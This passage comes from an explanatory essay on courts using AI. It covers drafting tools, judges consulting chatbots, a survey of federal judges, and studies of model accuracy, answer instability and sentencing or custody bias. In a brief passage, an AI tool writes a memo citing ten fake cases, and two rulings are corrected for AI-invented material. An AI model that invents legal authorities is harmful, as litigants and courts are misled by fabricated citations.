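Other tools are used at an earlier stage. In February 2025, the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, introduced Logos, which assesses cases and drafts rulings. The court wants faster and more uniform decisions in disputes that recur in large numbers. In Rio de Janeiro's state court, judges can ask a tool called ASSIS for a draft based on the case file and earlier decisions. The labor courts' ChatJT draws on case law from first instance up to the Superior Labor Court and helps judges rule consistently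 with it. Since May 2025, a version has run inside the electronic case system.

When a model drafts a complete ruling from a case file, it will choose the outcome if the judge does not supply one. National rules from March 2025 forbid judges to ask generative AI what they should decide, but requesting a draft without specifying the outcome can amount to the same thing. The rule would be easier to enforce if the tools produced no draft until the judge had entered an outcome, as Shenzhen's tool is supposed to do.

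### Tools for one kind of case

Some German courts use software that reuses wording from earlier judgments. The local court in Frankfurt, near the country's largest airport, receives thousands of passenger claims over delayed and cancelled flights. It tested a tool called Frauke, which takes details such as the flight and the length of the delay from the parties' submissions and suggests matching paragraphs from the court's previous judgments. The judge then chooses the ones that fit. Stuttgart's higher regional court, which had a large number of appeals over diesel emissions, tried a related tool called OLGA, which groups cases by features such as engine type.

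Text modules of this kind cannot contain a newly invented precedent, but the software can still propose the wrong paragraph, for instance one about bad weather when the airline had blamed a strike. The modules help only when cases are nearly alike. Ferrari and colleagues quote IBM, which worked on both tools, describing judges who had to "repeatedly write almost identical judgments". IBM also reports that some systems cut processing time by more than half, but it sells such systems, so independent figures would carry more weight.

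In the Netherlands, the Rotterdam district court has run a pilot in which AI helps write the reasons for criminal sentences. The judges first decide on guilt and punishment, then the model drafts the passage explaining the sentence, and the judges check and edit it. Shenzhen follows the same order, but Rotterdam limits AI drafting to this one part of the judgment. The passage is delicate because it explains to a convicted person why the court chose prison over a fine, and a fluent draft could give weight to circumstances that the judges hardly discussed.

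Stanford researchers have built a tool that looks for reasons to deny a default judgment, which a claimant can win because the other side does not respond. A court could have issued one against Tom if he had ignored Maria's claim. In California, defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases, so usually only the court checks the claim. Court staff have a few minutes per case to verify about a dozen legal requirements.

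In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a California court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and collects them. In 37 cases, the court should have required the debt buyer to correct its papers before granting the judgment. In four more, the amount was too high, and another four had defects that should have prevented any default judgment, such as a claim filed after the legal time limit.

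Their Default Assistant turns the scanned file into text and, for each requirement, fetches the four or ten pages most likely to matter. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the relevant quotations and tables. The software then searches for each one in the original file and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the model writes whether the requirement is met and why, with links to the highlighted passages. The check prevents the model from quoting documents that do not exist, but the model may still misread a real one, such as a bank statement.

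Worledge and colleagues tested the tool with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, half of the group with the tool and half without. Students who used it were 5.6% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster, with the largest gains where they had to search long documents. Each case had a ten-minute limit, and the software recorded any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Slower students therefore missed defects in requirements they hadn't reached, so part of the gain in accuracy may be a gain in speed. The time limit is not unrealistic, since court staff also run out of time. However, the participants were students in an evening session, and the researchers present the tool as a proof of concept.

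The tool also has a different purpose from a drafting model. It helps a reviewer find faults in a claim that no opponent has contested, while a model asked to write reasons for a given outcome has to make one side's case look good.

### Agencies and arbitrators

Many binding decisions come from bodies other than courts. In Nevada, people denied unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee at the state's employment agency. In 2024, the state approved a contract with Google for a system that drafts the referee's decision from the hearing transcript and the evidence. Officials expected the writing to take as little as five minutes in some cases, down from several hours. A human referee reviews the draft before the agency issues it.

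Here the model writes its draft before any human decision is recorded, and factual mistakes are hard to correct later. A claimant can take the case to court, but Nevada's courts generally accept the agency's factual findings if some evidence supports them. If the model misreads when someone resigned and the referee overlooks the error, a judge may never reconsider the date.

The American Arbitration Association, a private organization that administers disputes, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with construction disputes argued entirely in writing, and both sides must agree to use it. Its developers trained the model on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. The model summarizes each side's claims and lets the parties correct the summary, then analyzes the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it.

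The parties' check on the summary is a good idea that courts could copy. It would have given Tom a chance to object that his text message was missing. Consent also makes the arrangement easier to defend than it would be in court, where the defendant didn't choose to be. Consent is especially important because American courts set aside arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, which usually don't include ordinary mistakes about facts or law.

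### American judges and their own tools

In the United States, individual judges have mostly decided for themselves how to use AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, starts preparing for a hearing by having an AI tool produce a timeline and a list of claims from the parties' filings. Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, reports that Rodriguez's clerks used to need up to an hour to produce a timeline. Rodriguez may also ask the tool for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument or questions to put to a lawyer.

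When a party in an age discrimination suit asks Judge Rodriguez to decide without a trial, the papers can include volumes of witness testimony. He describes uploading everything and asking an AI tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. In areas of law he knows particularly well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling, but only after he has decided. He calls the tool "an extra set of eyes" and says he also does his own preparation. His practice is stricter than the Shenzhen order alone, because he also limits drafting to subjects where he is most likely to notice a mistake, but it depends entirely on his own discipline.

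Some state courts are testing tools built for judges. Los Angeles County's superior court announced a one-year pilot in March 2026 with the start-up Learned Hand, limited to certain civil motions. The company reports that Michigan's Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states also use its product. In Florida's 14th Circuit, judges are trying AI on both closed and active cases. Its chief judge, Christopher Patterson, told Wu that the judges ask a tool to analyze the law based on the parties' filings, and that starting from a draft always saves time. He insists that judges must not substitute the tool's judgment for their own. But an analysis of whether the law supports a claim is close to a proposed outcome, so it can anchor a judge much as a finished draft can.

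### Asking a model what words mean

A few judges have asked chatbots questions and discussed the answers in their opinions. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper whose insurance covered "landscaping" had installed an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked chatbots whether that work counted as landscaping. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Newsom suggested in a separate opinion that judges might consider using language models as one aid among several for finding the ordinary meaning of words. He argued that models are trained on an enormous amount of everyday writing, while dictionaries reflect the choices of a few editors.

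Newsom returned to the idea that September in *United States v. Deleon*, where the question was whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him. Newsom asked three models for the phrase's ordinary meaning, ten times each. The 30 answers varied in wording but had a common core, and he found the variation reassuring because people also define words slightly differently. Here too, he agreed with a result that the court had reached without AI.

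Repeating a question shows how stable a model's answer is, but a model can give the same wrong answer 30 times. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the idea that such questions make interpretation more objective. A judge who infers ordinary meaning from a model still has to make discretionary choices. The judge picks the model and the question, and asking what "landscaping" means is different from asking whether installing a trampoline is landscaping. This discretion is a good reason to print the exact questions, as Newsom did, so that readers can repeat them. It does not show that dictionaries are better, since a judge also chooses among those.

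In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia's appeals court overturned the animal cruelty conviction of a woman who had left her dog in a car on a very hot day with the windows slightly open. The court found too little evidence that the dog had suffered. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented because he thought the danger was common knowledge. He described the facts to ChatGPT, which answered that leaving the dog there was harmful. Its answer was less definite when he asked about a dog left out in the cold, as in an earlier case.

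The comparison question was a sensible precaution, because it suggested that the chatbot was not simply agreeing that every such situation is dangerous. But a model can also give correct answers that only veterinarians would know, so its answer was evidence about dogs in hot cars rather than about what ordinary people know, which the dissent needed to show. *Ross* also differed from the trampoline case because the answer supported a criminal conviction, and the defendant had no opportunity at her trial to challenge it.

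### How many federal judges draft with AI

Newsom and Deahl are unusual because they published their questions. The best figures on ordinary practice come from a December 2025 Northwestern University survey. Its team included Rodriguez and Daniel Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern's law school. LawNext reports that the researchers wrote to 502 randomly selected federal judges and 112 responded.

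Of those who answered, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The most common uses were legal research (30%) and document review (15.5%). AI was used by 1.8% to draft orders, opinions or other documents that courts file in cases, and by 2.7% to edit them. In response to another question, 1.8% said they used AI to "make decisions" and 4.5% said they used it to "inform" them.

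In a sample of about 110, 1.8% is two judges. The survey's overall margin of error, about nine percentage points, is too coarse for such a small share, but a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 6%. AI drafting was rare among federal judges at the end of 2025, but the survey is too small to show whether a handful of judges used it or a hundred. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the share may well have grown.

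Nearly four in five of the selected judges did not respond, and judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond. Some may have understated their AI use because it could embarrass them. The survey excluded state judges, who handle most American cases. Judges could also interpret "AI" differently. Only 38.4% reported never using any of the listed tools, which included the AI features of the legal database Westlaw, yet 50.9% said in answer to another question that they did not use AI in their work.

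Judges may also not know whether their staff used AI to prepare a draft. Staff used AI for research more often than judges did, at 39.8%, and several judges were unsure how their staff used it. One judge said that a clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked AI to write its own version, which cited eleven cases, ten of them fake. In 2025, two federal judges had to correct rulings that contained invented material. One attributed the error to a clerk's use of AI and the other to an intern's. A survey that relied on these judges' own answers before the errors were found would not have counted either of them as drafting with AI.

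## Whether language models reach the legally correct result

An AI draft that proposes an outcome is useful only if the outcome is usually right, and in law that is hard to measure. Some researchers write a case so that the law points to one answer, then count how often a model gives it. Others count how often a model agrees with the court in real cases. The best models of 2025 did very well on a made-up case when the researchers supplied both the facts and the law. On questions that divide judges, somewhat older models often changed their answers when the question was reworded or even repeated verbatim.

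### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The appeal closely follows a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting the army's crimes. The outcome depends on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support toward the crimes.

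Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant, which gave four versions of the case. Judges received either a precedent that did not require specific direction, which supports the conviction, or one that did, which supports reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude after the war has little to do with whether he aided crimes during it. Formalism, the view that judges apply legal rules alone, predicts that only the precedent will matter. Legal realism predicts that sympathy for the defendant will matter too.

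Each judge worked alone and had an hour. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each version 25 times. They first had it summarize the trial judgment and the precedent, which were too long for it. The differences they report imply the following rates of upholding the conviction, including those of law students in a later experiment.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
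| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The gap is largest in the first row. When the precedent supported conviction, most judges still reversed for the sympathetic defendant, while GPT-4o never did. Posner and Saran conclude that the model is a competent judge that, much like the students, applies precedent correctly and disregards sympathy.

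In the lower half of the table, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 76% of runs even when the precedent pointed to reversal, only 22 percentage points less often than with the other precedent. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans toward upholding decisions, as appeal courts usually do. Upholding the conviction was not strictly an error, because the precedent was persuasive, not binding. The judges responded to precedent even less, and if anything in the wrong direction, but each version had only about eight judges, so a few votes could have produced that pattern.

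Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too. Sympathy still had no measurable effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time and added policy reasons. They then asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, and it disagreed with the conviction much more often when the precedent called for reversal. The law and the facts were the same, so a court could get different results depending on whether it asked a model to decide an appeal or comment on it.

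Posner and Saran repeated the original test on six newer models, each at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. All except GPT-4.1 decided more like the students than like the judges. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest, read every document in full, responded to precedent and showed no effect of sympathy, though some of the others did. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o never read the sympathetic details because their summaries left them out. That seems unlikely, because those details were in the statement of facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

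### A car accident with a built-in answer

Because few judges ever decide a war crimes appeal, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges a more ordinary case. In that case, Beatrice is severely injured in a car that her friend Gary is driving. A court values her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law, as the materials describe it, would cap that sum at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The accident happens in one of these states, and both friends live in the other. The judge must decide only which state's law applies.

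Which state's law applies depends on where Beatrice sues. Wyoming has a firm rule of applying the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota more flexibly applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied the place of the accident and whether Beatrice or Gary was more sympathetic, making eight versions in all.

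GPT-5 gave the intended answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Neither significantly favored the more sympathetic party. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92%, GPT-4o at 90%, o4-mini at 79% and Llama 4 Maverick at 75%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%.

GPT-4.1 was right in every run under South Dakota's standard and wrong in every run under Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the law of the friends' home state. Its score alone doesn't show this pattern. A judge with this misconception would get her own cases wrong, but if a whole court system relied on such a model, the same mistake could appear in every courtroom.

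The experimenters counted any answer other than the one they intended as an "error". That definition is fair for Wyoming's rule but debatable for South Dakota's standard, under which a shared home state is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship. Posner and Saran think a court applying that standard could lawfully choose the place of the accident instead. Of the 61 judges, 48 received the South Dakota version, and 22 of them (46%) gave the intended answer, compared with 10 of the 13 (77%) who received the Wyoming version. The fairest human figure to compare with GPT-5's 100% may therefore be 77%, although 13 judges are too few for a reliable estimate.

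Still, many of the South Dakota answers were plain mistakes. In 14 of the 26 decisions that departed from the intended result, the judge considered where the two friends lived at the time of the trial, after Gary had moved away, instead of at the time of the accident, as the law requires. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions, and GPT-5 never made it. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they might do better in a real case, but a good model could help them catch this kind of mistake.

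The experiment cannot show whether judges obey rules more than standards, because the two states' laws differ in content as well as in form. A judge who feels that an accident belongs under the law of the place where it happened would seem to follow the law in Wyoming but not in South Dakota. Some judges may also have disliked the cap. Under the intended answers, the cap applied in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. In Wyoming, two judges openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid it. Whether judges should bend a rule to spare an injured person such a result is a question about values that counting errors cannot settle.

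The case is also much simpler than most real ones. A fictional earlier judge has found the facts and set the damages. Both sides explain the relevant law, the file includes the full texts, and there are only two possible answers. In Maria's case, this would be like telling the model that Tom had paid nothing and asking from what date he owes interest. GPT-5's perfect score is impressive because so many judges failed the same test, but the 200 runs cover eight versions of a single dispute.

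### Human rights cases and the value of supplied law

Courts can give a drafting model legal material to work from, and the choice of material seems to matter a great deal. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested this with 13 real cases from the European Court of Human Rights on Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of assembly. In a typical case, police might use water cannons on a demonstration that the organizers had not declared to the authorities. The model receives a short official summary of each case, decides whether the state violated Article 11, and writes the reasons.

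The researchers tested six setups, which differed in the legal material the model received. The first gave it only the case summary. The second added an outline of the steps in the Court's legal test, such as whether the state interfered with an assembly and whether it had a good enough justification. The third used RAG to fetch passages from the Court's guide to Article 11. The fourth instead used a map of the doctrine, which links each step of the test to its questions, precedents and examples.

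The last two versions combined the passages and the map. One placed them side by side. In the other, GPT-5 first merged them into a plan for the judgment. It listed the legal questions in the case, attached passages and precedents to each, and marked which questions seemed decisive. It had instructions not to answer the questions.

Seven models then wrote judgments: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, which the researchers counted as two models. The table gives averages across all seven.

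| Material supplied | Same outcome as the Court | Score for the written answer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Case summary only | 73% | 0.64 |
| Outline of the legal test | 75% | 0.64 |
| Passages from the guide | 80% | 0.68 |
| Map of the doctrine | 87% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, side by side | 90% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, merged into a plan | 96% | 0.78 |

Telling a model which legal test to apply hardly helped, probably because it had already learned the test. Specific, well-organized material helped much more on average, but not for every model. With only the summary, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the Court in all 13 cases. Gemini 3 Pro matched it in five with the summary and 11 with the merged plan. GPT-5 at high effort fell from 11 matches to seven when it received passages from the guide. A court should therefore test its retrieval system together with the model it plans to use.

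With only thirteen cases, each one changes a model's score by almost eight percentage points. The scores are also hard to interpret because Engel and colleagues do not report how often the Court found a violation. If the Court found one in nearly every case, a model could score well by always answering "violation".

Some models' training data may also have included the Court's published judgments. Engel and colleagues therefore included two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose training data ended before the Court decided any of the 13 cases. Given only the summary, GPT-4o matched the Court in 77% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 64%. Both reached 100% when passages from the guide were added. The researchers argue that memorization cannot explain these gains, because a model that had memorized the result would not need the extra material.

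But the extra material may have contained clues to the outcomes. The guide dates from 2025, after the Court had decided the test cases, so it may discuss some of them. GPT-5, which prepared the merged plan for every model, was trained on data up to September 2024, which may have included some of the results. A repeat of the experiment should use an older guide and prepare the plan with an older model.

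Language models, including several of the models being tested, also graded the written answers, mostly by comparing the reasons with the Court's. The extra material improved the citation of precedents and sources most. Overall improvement was larger on a second, composite score, which rose from 0.48 to 0.70. However, in the published figures, the scores of answers written without retrieval seem to have been reduced by a quarter, although the paper's definition would leave them unchanged.

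A high composite score only weakly predicted that the outcome would match the Court's (AUC 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50). Judges should therefore not take a draft's strong reasoning as a sign that its result is right.

### When the same question gets a different answer

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested models on harder questions, drawn from 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into the facts and the best arguments for both sides, with the names changed. They then asked three other models who should win, repeating each question 20 times with the temperature set to zero to minimize randomness.

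Claude 3.5 gave at least one conflicting answer on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. In a smaller test at a higher temperature, o1 did so on 14 of 50. The cause is uncertain because the companies do not disclose how they run their models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suspect tiny rounding differences, which can arise when the calculation is done on a different computer or in a different order. If such a difference changes one word early in an answer, the rest may differ too.

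These figures sound worse than they are, because a question counted as unstable even if 19 of 20 answers agreed. A legal expert who compared conflicting answers found no unsound analysis, only answers that weighed the same arguments differently. GPT-4o agreed with the courts 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 53% and Gemini 1.5 46%, all close to chance. But in each case one of the three judges had disagreed with the court's decision, and another panel might have ruled the other way.

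A judge who dislikes an AI draft can simply generate another, whereas a litigant normally cannot keep asking for new judges until a panel agrees with him. If the court keeps only the last draft, nobody else will know whether the model also wrote a competent judgment for the other side.

Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, studied the kind of question Judge Newsom had asked about landscaping and trampolines. They gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and worded the question about each in nine ways. One version asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no", another put "no" first, and another asked whether the customer was not covered.

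Such changes sometimes led the models to completely different conclusions. At best, the models' answers correlated moderately with those of 1,338 people in an earlier survey. Purushothama and colleagues tested GPT-4 and 14 models with downloadable weights, and measured the first word of each model's answer without letting it reason beforehand. A current model that reasons before answering may be more stable.

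They also describe two earlier experiments with similar results. Choi had five legal questions reworded 2,000 times each, and Waldon and colleagues used two scenarios to show how easily a subtle edit could change a model's answer. *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2025) found that answers to constitutional questions also depended heavily on wording and on counterarguments. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo with the court in eight federal appeals on the US west coast, and the two disagreed half the time about whether a legal text was ambiguous.

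*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) proposes a more demanding test than simple stability, in which a model's reasoning should change when, and only when, the facts change in a legally important way. In Maria's case, a signed receipt should help Tom, but a different job should not. The paper reports that current models were often unstable by this measure. GPT-5 passed a small version of the test in the accident case, where the correct answer depended on the place of the accident but not on the friends' personal qualities.

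Newer models still make mistakes with some legal rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on written rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit. The leading models made no mistakes in one set of 43 scenarios, but had difficulty with exceptions to exceptions. For example, a debt claim might expire after some years unless the debtor has acknowledged the debt, but an acknowledgment that came too late would not count. In the hardest scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected a 59-year-old veteran in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 was right in all three.

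Several of the paper's results also changed in a repeat of its tests six weeks later, despite the same instructions and no announced new version of the models. A court that approves a model after testing it would therefore have to keep that exact version or repeat the tests regularly.

Arguments can change a model's answer too. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested recent models on hard questions from real cases and advises anyone adopting one for legal decisions to check how persuadable it is. Some persuadability is desirable, because judges should be open to good arguments. The paper does not compare the models with senior lawyers or judges, so it is hard to say how much is too much.

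GPT-5's 200 correct answers are consistent with the findings on instability, because the accident case came with all the relevant law and had an intended answer, while the split appeals were close enough to divide experienced judges. The high instability figures also come from late-2024 models, and newer ones may be more stable. A court could ask a model the same question several times in different words and treat conflicting answers as a warning that the case is close. Matching answers would be less informative, since GPT-4.1 was wrong about Wyoming's rule every time.

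### What the tests do not cover

In most of these experiments, the model gives an outcome and at most a short explanation. In benchmarks of full judgment writing, such as the Chinese benchmark JuDGE, it writes the whole judgment. JuDGE gives the model a description of the facts of a criminal case, then checks the charge, sentence and statutes in its draft against the real judgment and measures how similar the two texts are. This can catch a wrong statute or an unusual sentence. But because drafts are scored on their similarity to the court's judgment, one that corrects a mistake by the court could lose points.

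All these tests also start from a written account of what happened. In Maria's case, the hardest question is whether Tom handed over €1,500 that evening. A judge can ask him where he got the cash, notice that his answer differs from his written defense, and ask Maria what she thought his text message meant. A model could help find contradictions in a transcript, but none of these experiments shows how well it would decide whom to believe.

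Researchers could test this by arranging cash payments between some pairs of volunteers but not others, then having all of them testify that a payment did or did not take place. Judges would hear the testimony live, and models would read the transcript. The researchers would know who had paid, unlike in a real trial.

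## Bias, values and outside influence in a model's drafts

Some legal questions have no answer that can be tested for correctness. A judge can apply a rule such as a speed limit by checking how fast the driver was going, but applying a standard such as a duty to drive "reasonably" requires weighing the driver's hurry against other people's safety. AI researchers use the term "value alignment" for making a system act on the values people intend it to have. In court, people also disagree about what those values should be, and a model's draft decision has to reflect some position on them even if nobody specified one.

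### Dividing a child's time

Czech judges decide how divorced parents share the care of their children according to the best interests of the child. The law does not favor either sex, but practice has long favored mothers. This is changing, and mothers received sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. The Czech Constitutional Court now treats alternating care as the default if certain conditions hold. A model that imitates older judgments could therefore give a different answer from one that follows the newer case law.

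In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four models to divide the children's time between the parents in an invented Czech divorce. One parent always had one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking, violence against the other parent, or having moved the children to Prague without consent. The parents were called Adam and Eve in half of the runs, and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other half. The table shows the average share of time the models gave to the parent with the problem.

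| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 35% | 33% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 49% | 32% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 41% | 39% | 42% |

Claude's apparent preference for Eve may partly be a recording error. When Eve had been violent toward her husband, Claude gave her 68% of the parenting time on average, while Parent2 got 30% for the same behavior. When Eve had repeatedly hurt the children, she got 67%, while Parent2 got 3% for doing the same. This could happen if Claude sometimes listed the parents' shares in the opposite order. The researchers generally did not keep the full answers, so this is hard to check.

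The other three models favored Eve by three to eight percentage points. Part of that gap remained without the names, perhaps because Parent2 had taken parental leave, which may be a legitimate reason to give her more time. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and did no significance tests. The results suggest that a parent's name can influence a model's answer, but they don't show how large the effect is.

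Even without bias toward a group, models can give advice that reflects different values. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models advised a client who had promised to do a job and then received a better offer. The client could break the contract and fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended this every time, Gemini Pro in 71.3% of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9%. All five correctly calculated when breaking the contract would pay, so the difference probably lay in whether they treated a promise as a moral commitment or merely as a choice between performing and paying, which legal scholars have debated for more than a century. A court that buys one of these models could take a side in that debate without noticing, although advising a client is a different task from deciding a case.

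### Should judges bend the rules?

In the experiments with the general and the car accident, most models followed the rules and ignored sympathy. People who welcome this formalism argue that equality before the law requires two people with the same case to get the same result, whether or not the judge likes them. Human judges often decide similar cases differently. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), 123 retired judges sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, and their sentences varied much more than those of GPT, Gemini and Claude.

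The models' sentences were also closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were, and the study treats this as a sign of accuracy. But a program that always gave the average sentence would beat almost every judge on this measure, even if the average were far too harsh.

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their research that Claude wrote and they edited, Posner and Saran defend judges who depart from rules. They doubt that there are many cases in which judges should follow rules strictly and emotion would only interfere. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their claim that judges can depart from rules that lead to "bad outcomes from a moral, social, or policy standpoint".

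Part of their argument is that GPT-4o decided like law students, who are presumably worse at judging than judges. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The resemblance to students is weak evidence, because experience may teach judges when a rule is unjust but may also make them more comfortable doing what they like, and the experiment does not distinguish between these effects.

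Judges may depart from a rule because the rule is flawed or because they sympathize with the defendant, and these are different reasons. In the war crimes experiment, judges departed from the precedent supporting conviction only for the general who regretted the violence. If the precedent was bad law, they should have departed from it for both defendants.

The Thai case of the sister who claimed a lump sum is a better test of the two views because the rule, which excluded siblings, was arguably flawed, and lawmakers changed it a year later. A formalist would say the system worked. If the court had paid her, siblings who had lost the same claim before other judges would have had good reason to complain, and the court would have spent public money on someone the statute excluded. The amendment helped siblings in general.

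A critic would answer that the change came too late for her, and that lawmakers are rarely so quick. Judges can also develop the law. If one judge had read the list of heirs generously, a higher court could have approved or rejected that reading for everyone. I think the formalist has the better argument here, because the list was explicit and lawmakers could change it. The case for departing from a rule is stronger when its wording is open to interpretation or lawmakers have ignored a known injustice for years.

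Current models may be poor at weighing a legal rule against the fairness of its result. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule and fairness. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rule when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

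If a drafting model behaved this way in the Thai case, the result would depend on a line in its instructions. "Apply the law" would leave the sister with nothing and "do what is just" would probably give her the money, but neither draft would contain the comparison that a judge should make. A court could instead ask for a draft that applies the rule strictly and a separate note on any hardship this causes, so that the judge would at least see there was something to weigh. These notes could also alert lawmakers to rules that cause hardship, which they might hear about less if routine drafts never mentioned it.

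### Sixty-five details that should not change a sentence

Models don't ignore everything irrelevant, which makes formalism harder to defend. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed one detail at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and had models pass sentence as a Chinese judge. The 65 details included the defendant's sex, ethnicity and wealth, the victim's age, the judge's religion, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast. For each detail, they excluded crimes where it could matter legally, such as bribery when the detail was the defendant's occupation.

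The study defines inconsistency as the share of cases in which the sentence changed when the detail did, and bias as changes that went in one direction, for example toward longer sentences for men. To detect bias, the researchers estimated each detail's average effect on the length of the prison sentence. They ran 96 such comparisons for each model and used a loose threshold, at which chance alone would produce about ten apparent effects. They also measured how far each model's sentences were from the real ones, and whether those errors were larger for some groups.

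The main experiment covered 15 models. The table shows one from each developer, at the setting that minimizes randomness.

| Model | Sentence changed with the detail | Biases found | Average distance from the real sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi 4 | 17% | 39 | 48 months |
| Google Gemini Flash 1.5 | 13% | 30 | 56 months |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 72B | 14% | 30 | 62 months |
| Zhipu GLM 4 | 14% | 27 | 60 months |
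| Meta Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 26 | 61 months |
| Amazon Nova Lite 1.0 | 19% | 23 | 58 months |
| DeepSeek R1-32B | 55% | 22 | 46 months |
| Mistral Small 3 | 19% | 19 | 70 months |
| Liquid AI LFM 40B | 59% | 12 | 111 months |

Fourteen of the 15 models had more biases than chance would explain. The exception, LFM 40B, is not a good example of fairness, because its sentences changed so often that a consistent preference would be hard to detect, and they were off by more than nine years on average. More accurate models tended to have more biases, perhaps because they had learned the patterns in real judgments, including unfair ones. Newer and larger models did no better, though most of those tested were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, unlike the best models of 2026.

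Many of the individual effects were small. On a five-year sentence, GLM 4's average effects amount to about two months less for a woman than for a man, three months less for a penniless defendant than for one with a million in savings, and four months more in a high court than in a primary court. GLM 4 Flash, a smaller model from the same company, gave women longer sentences than men. A court therefore cannot assume that a model's bias runs in the same direction as that of a closely related model.

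Courts could prevent some of these effects by leaving details out of what they give the model. A model doesn't need to know the judge's sexual orientation, which changed GLM 4's sentences by about five months. The level of the court is harder to hide, because it determines which procedure applies. Higher courts usually try more serious crimes, so a model may have learned to associate those courts with longer sentences even when the facts are the same.

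Nobody gave real judges the altered cases, so the study does not show whether judges or models are more biased. Hu and colleagues point out that many of the models' biases resemble those that earlier research found in courts, such as harsher sentences for people registered as rural residents. It is therefore plausible that the models learned these biases from court judgments.

### Comparisons with people

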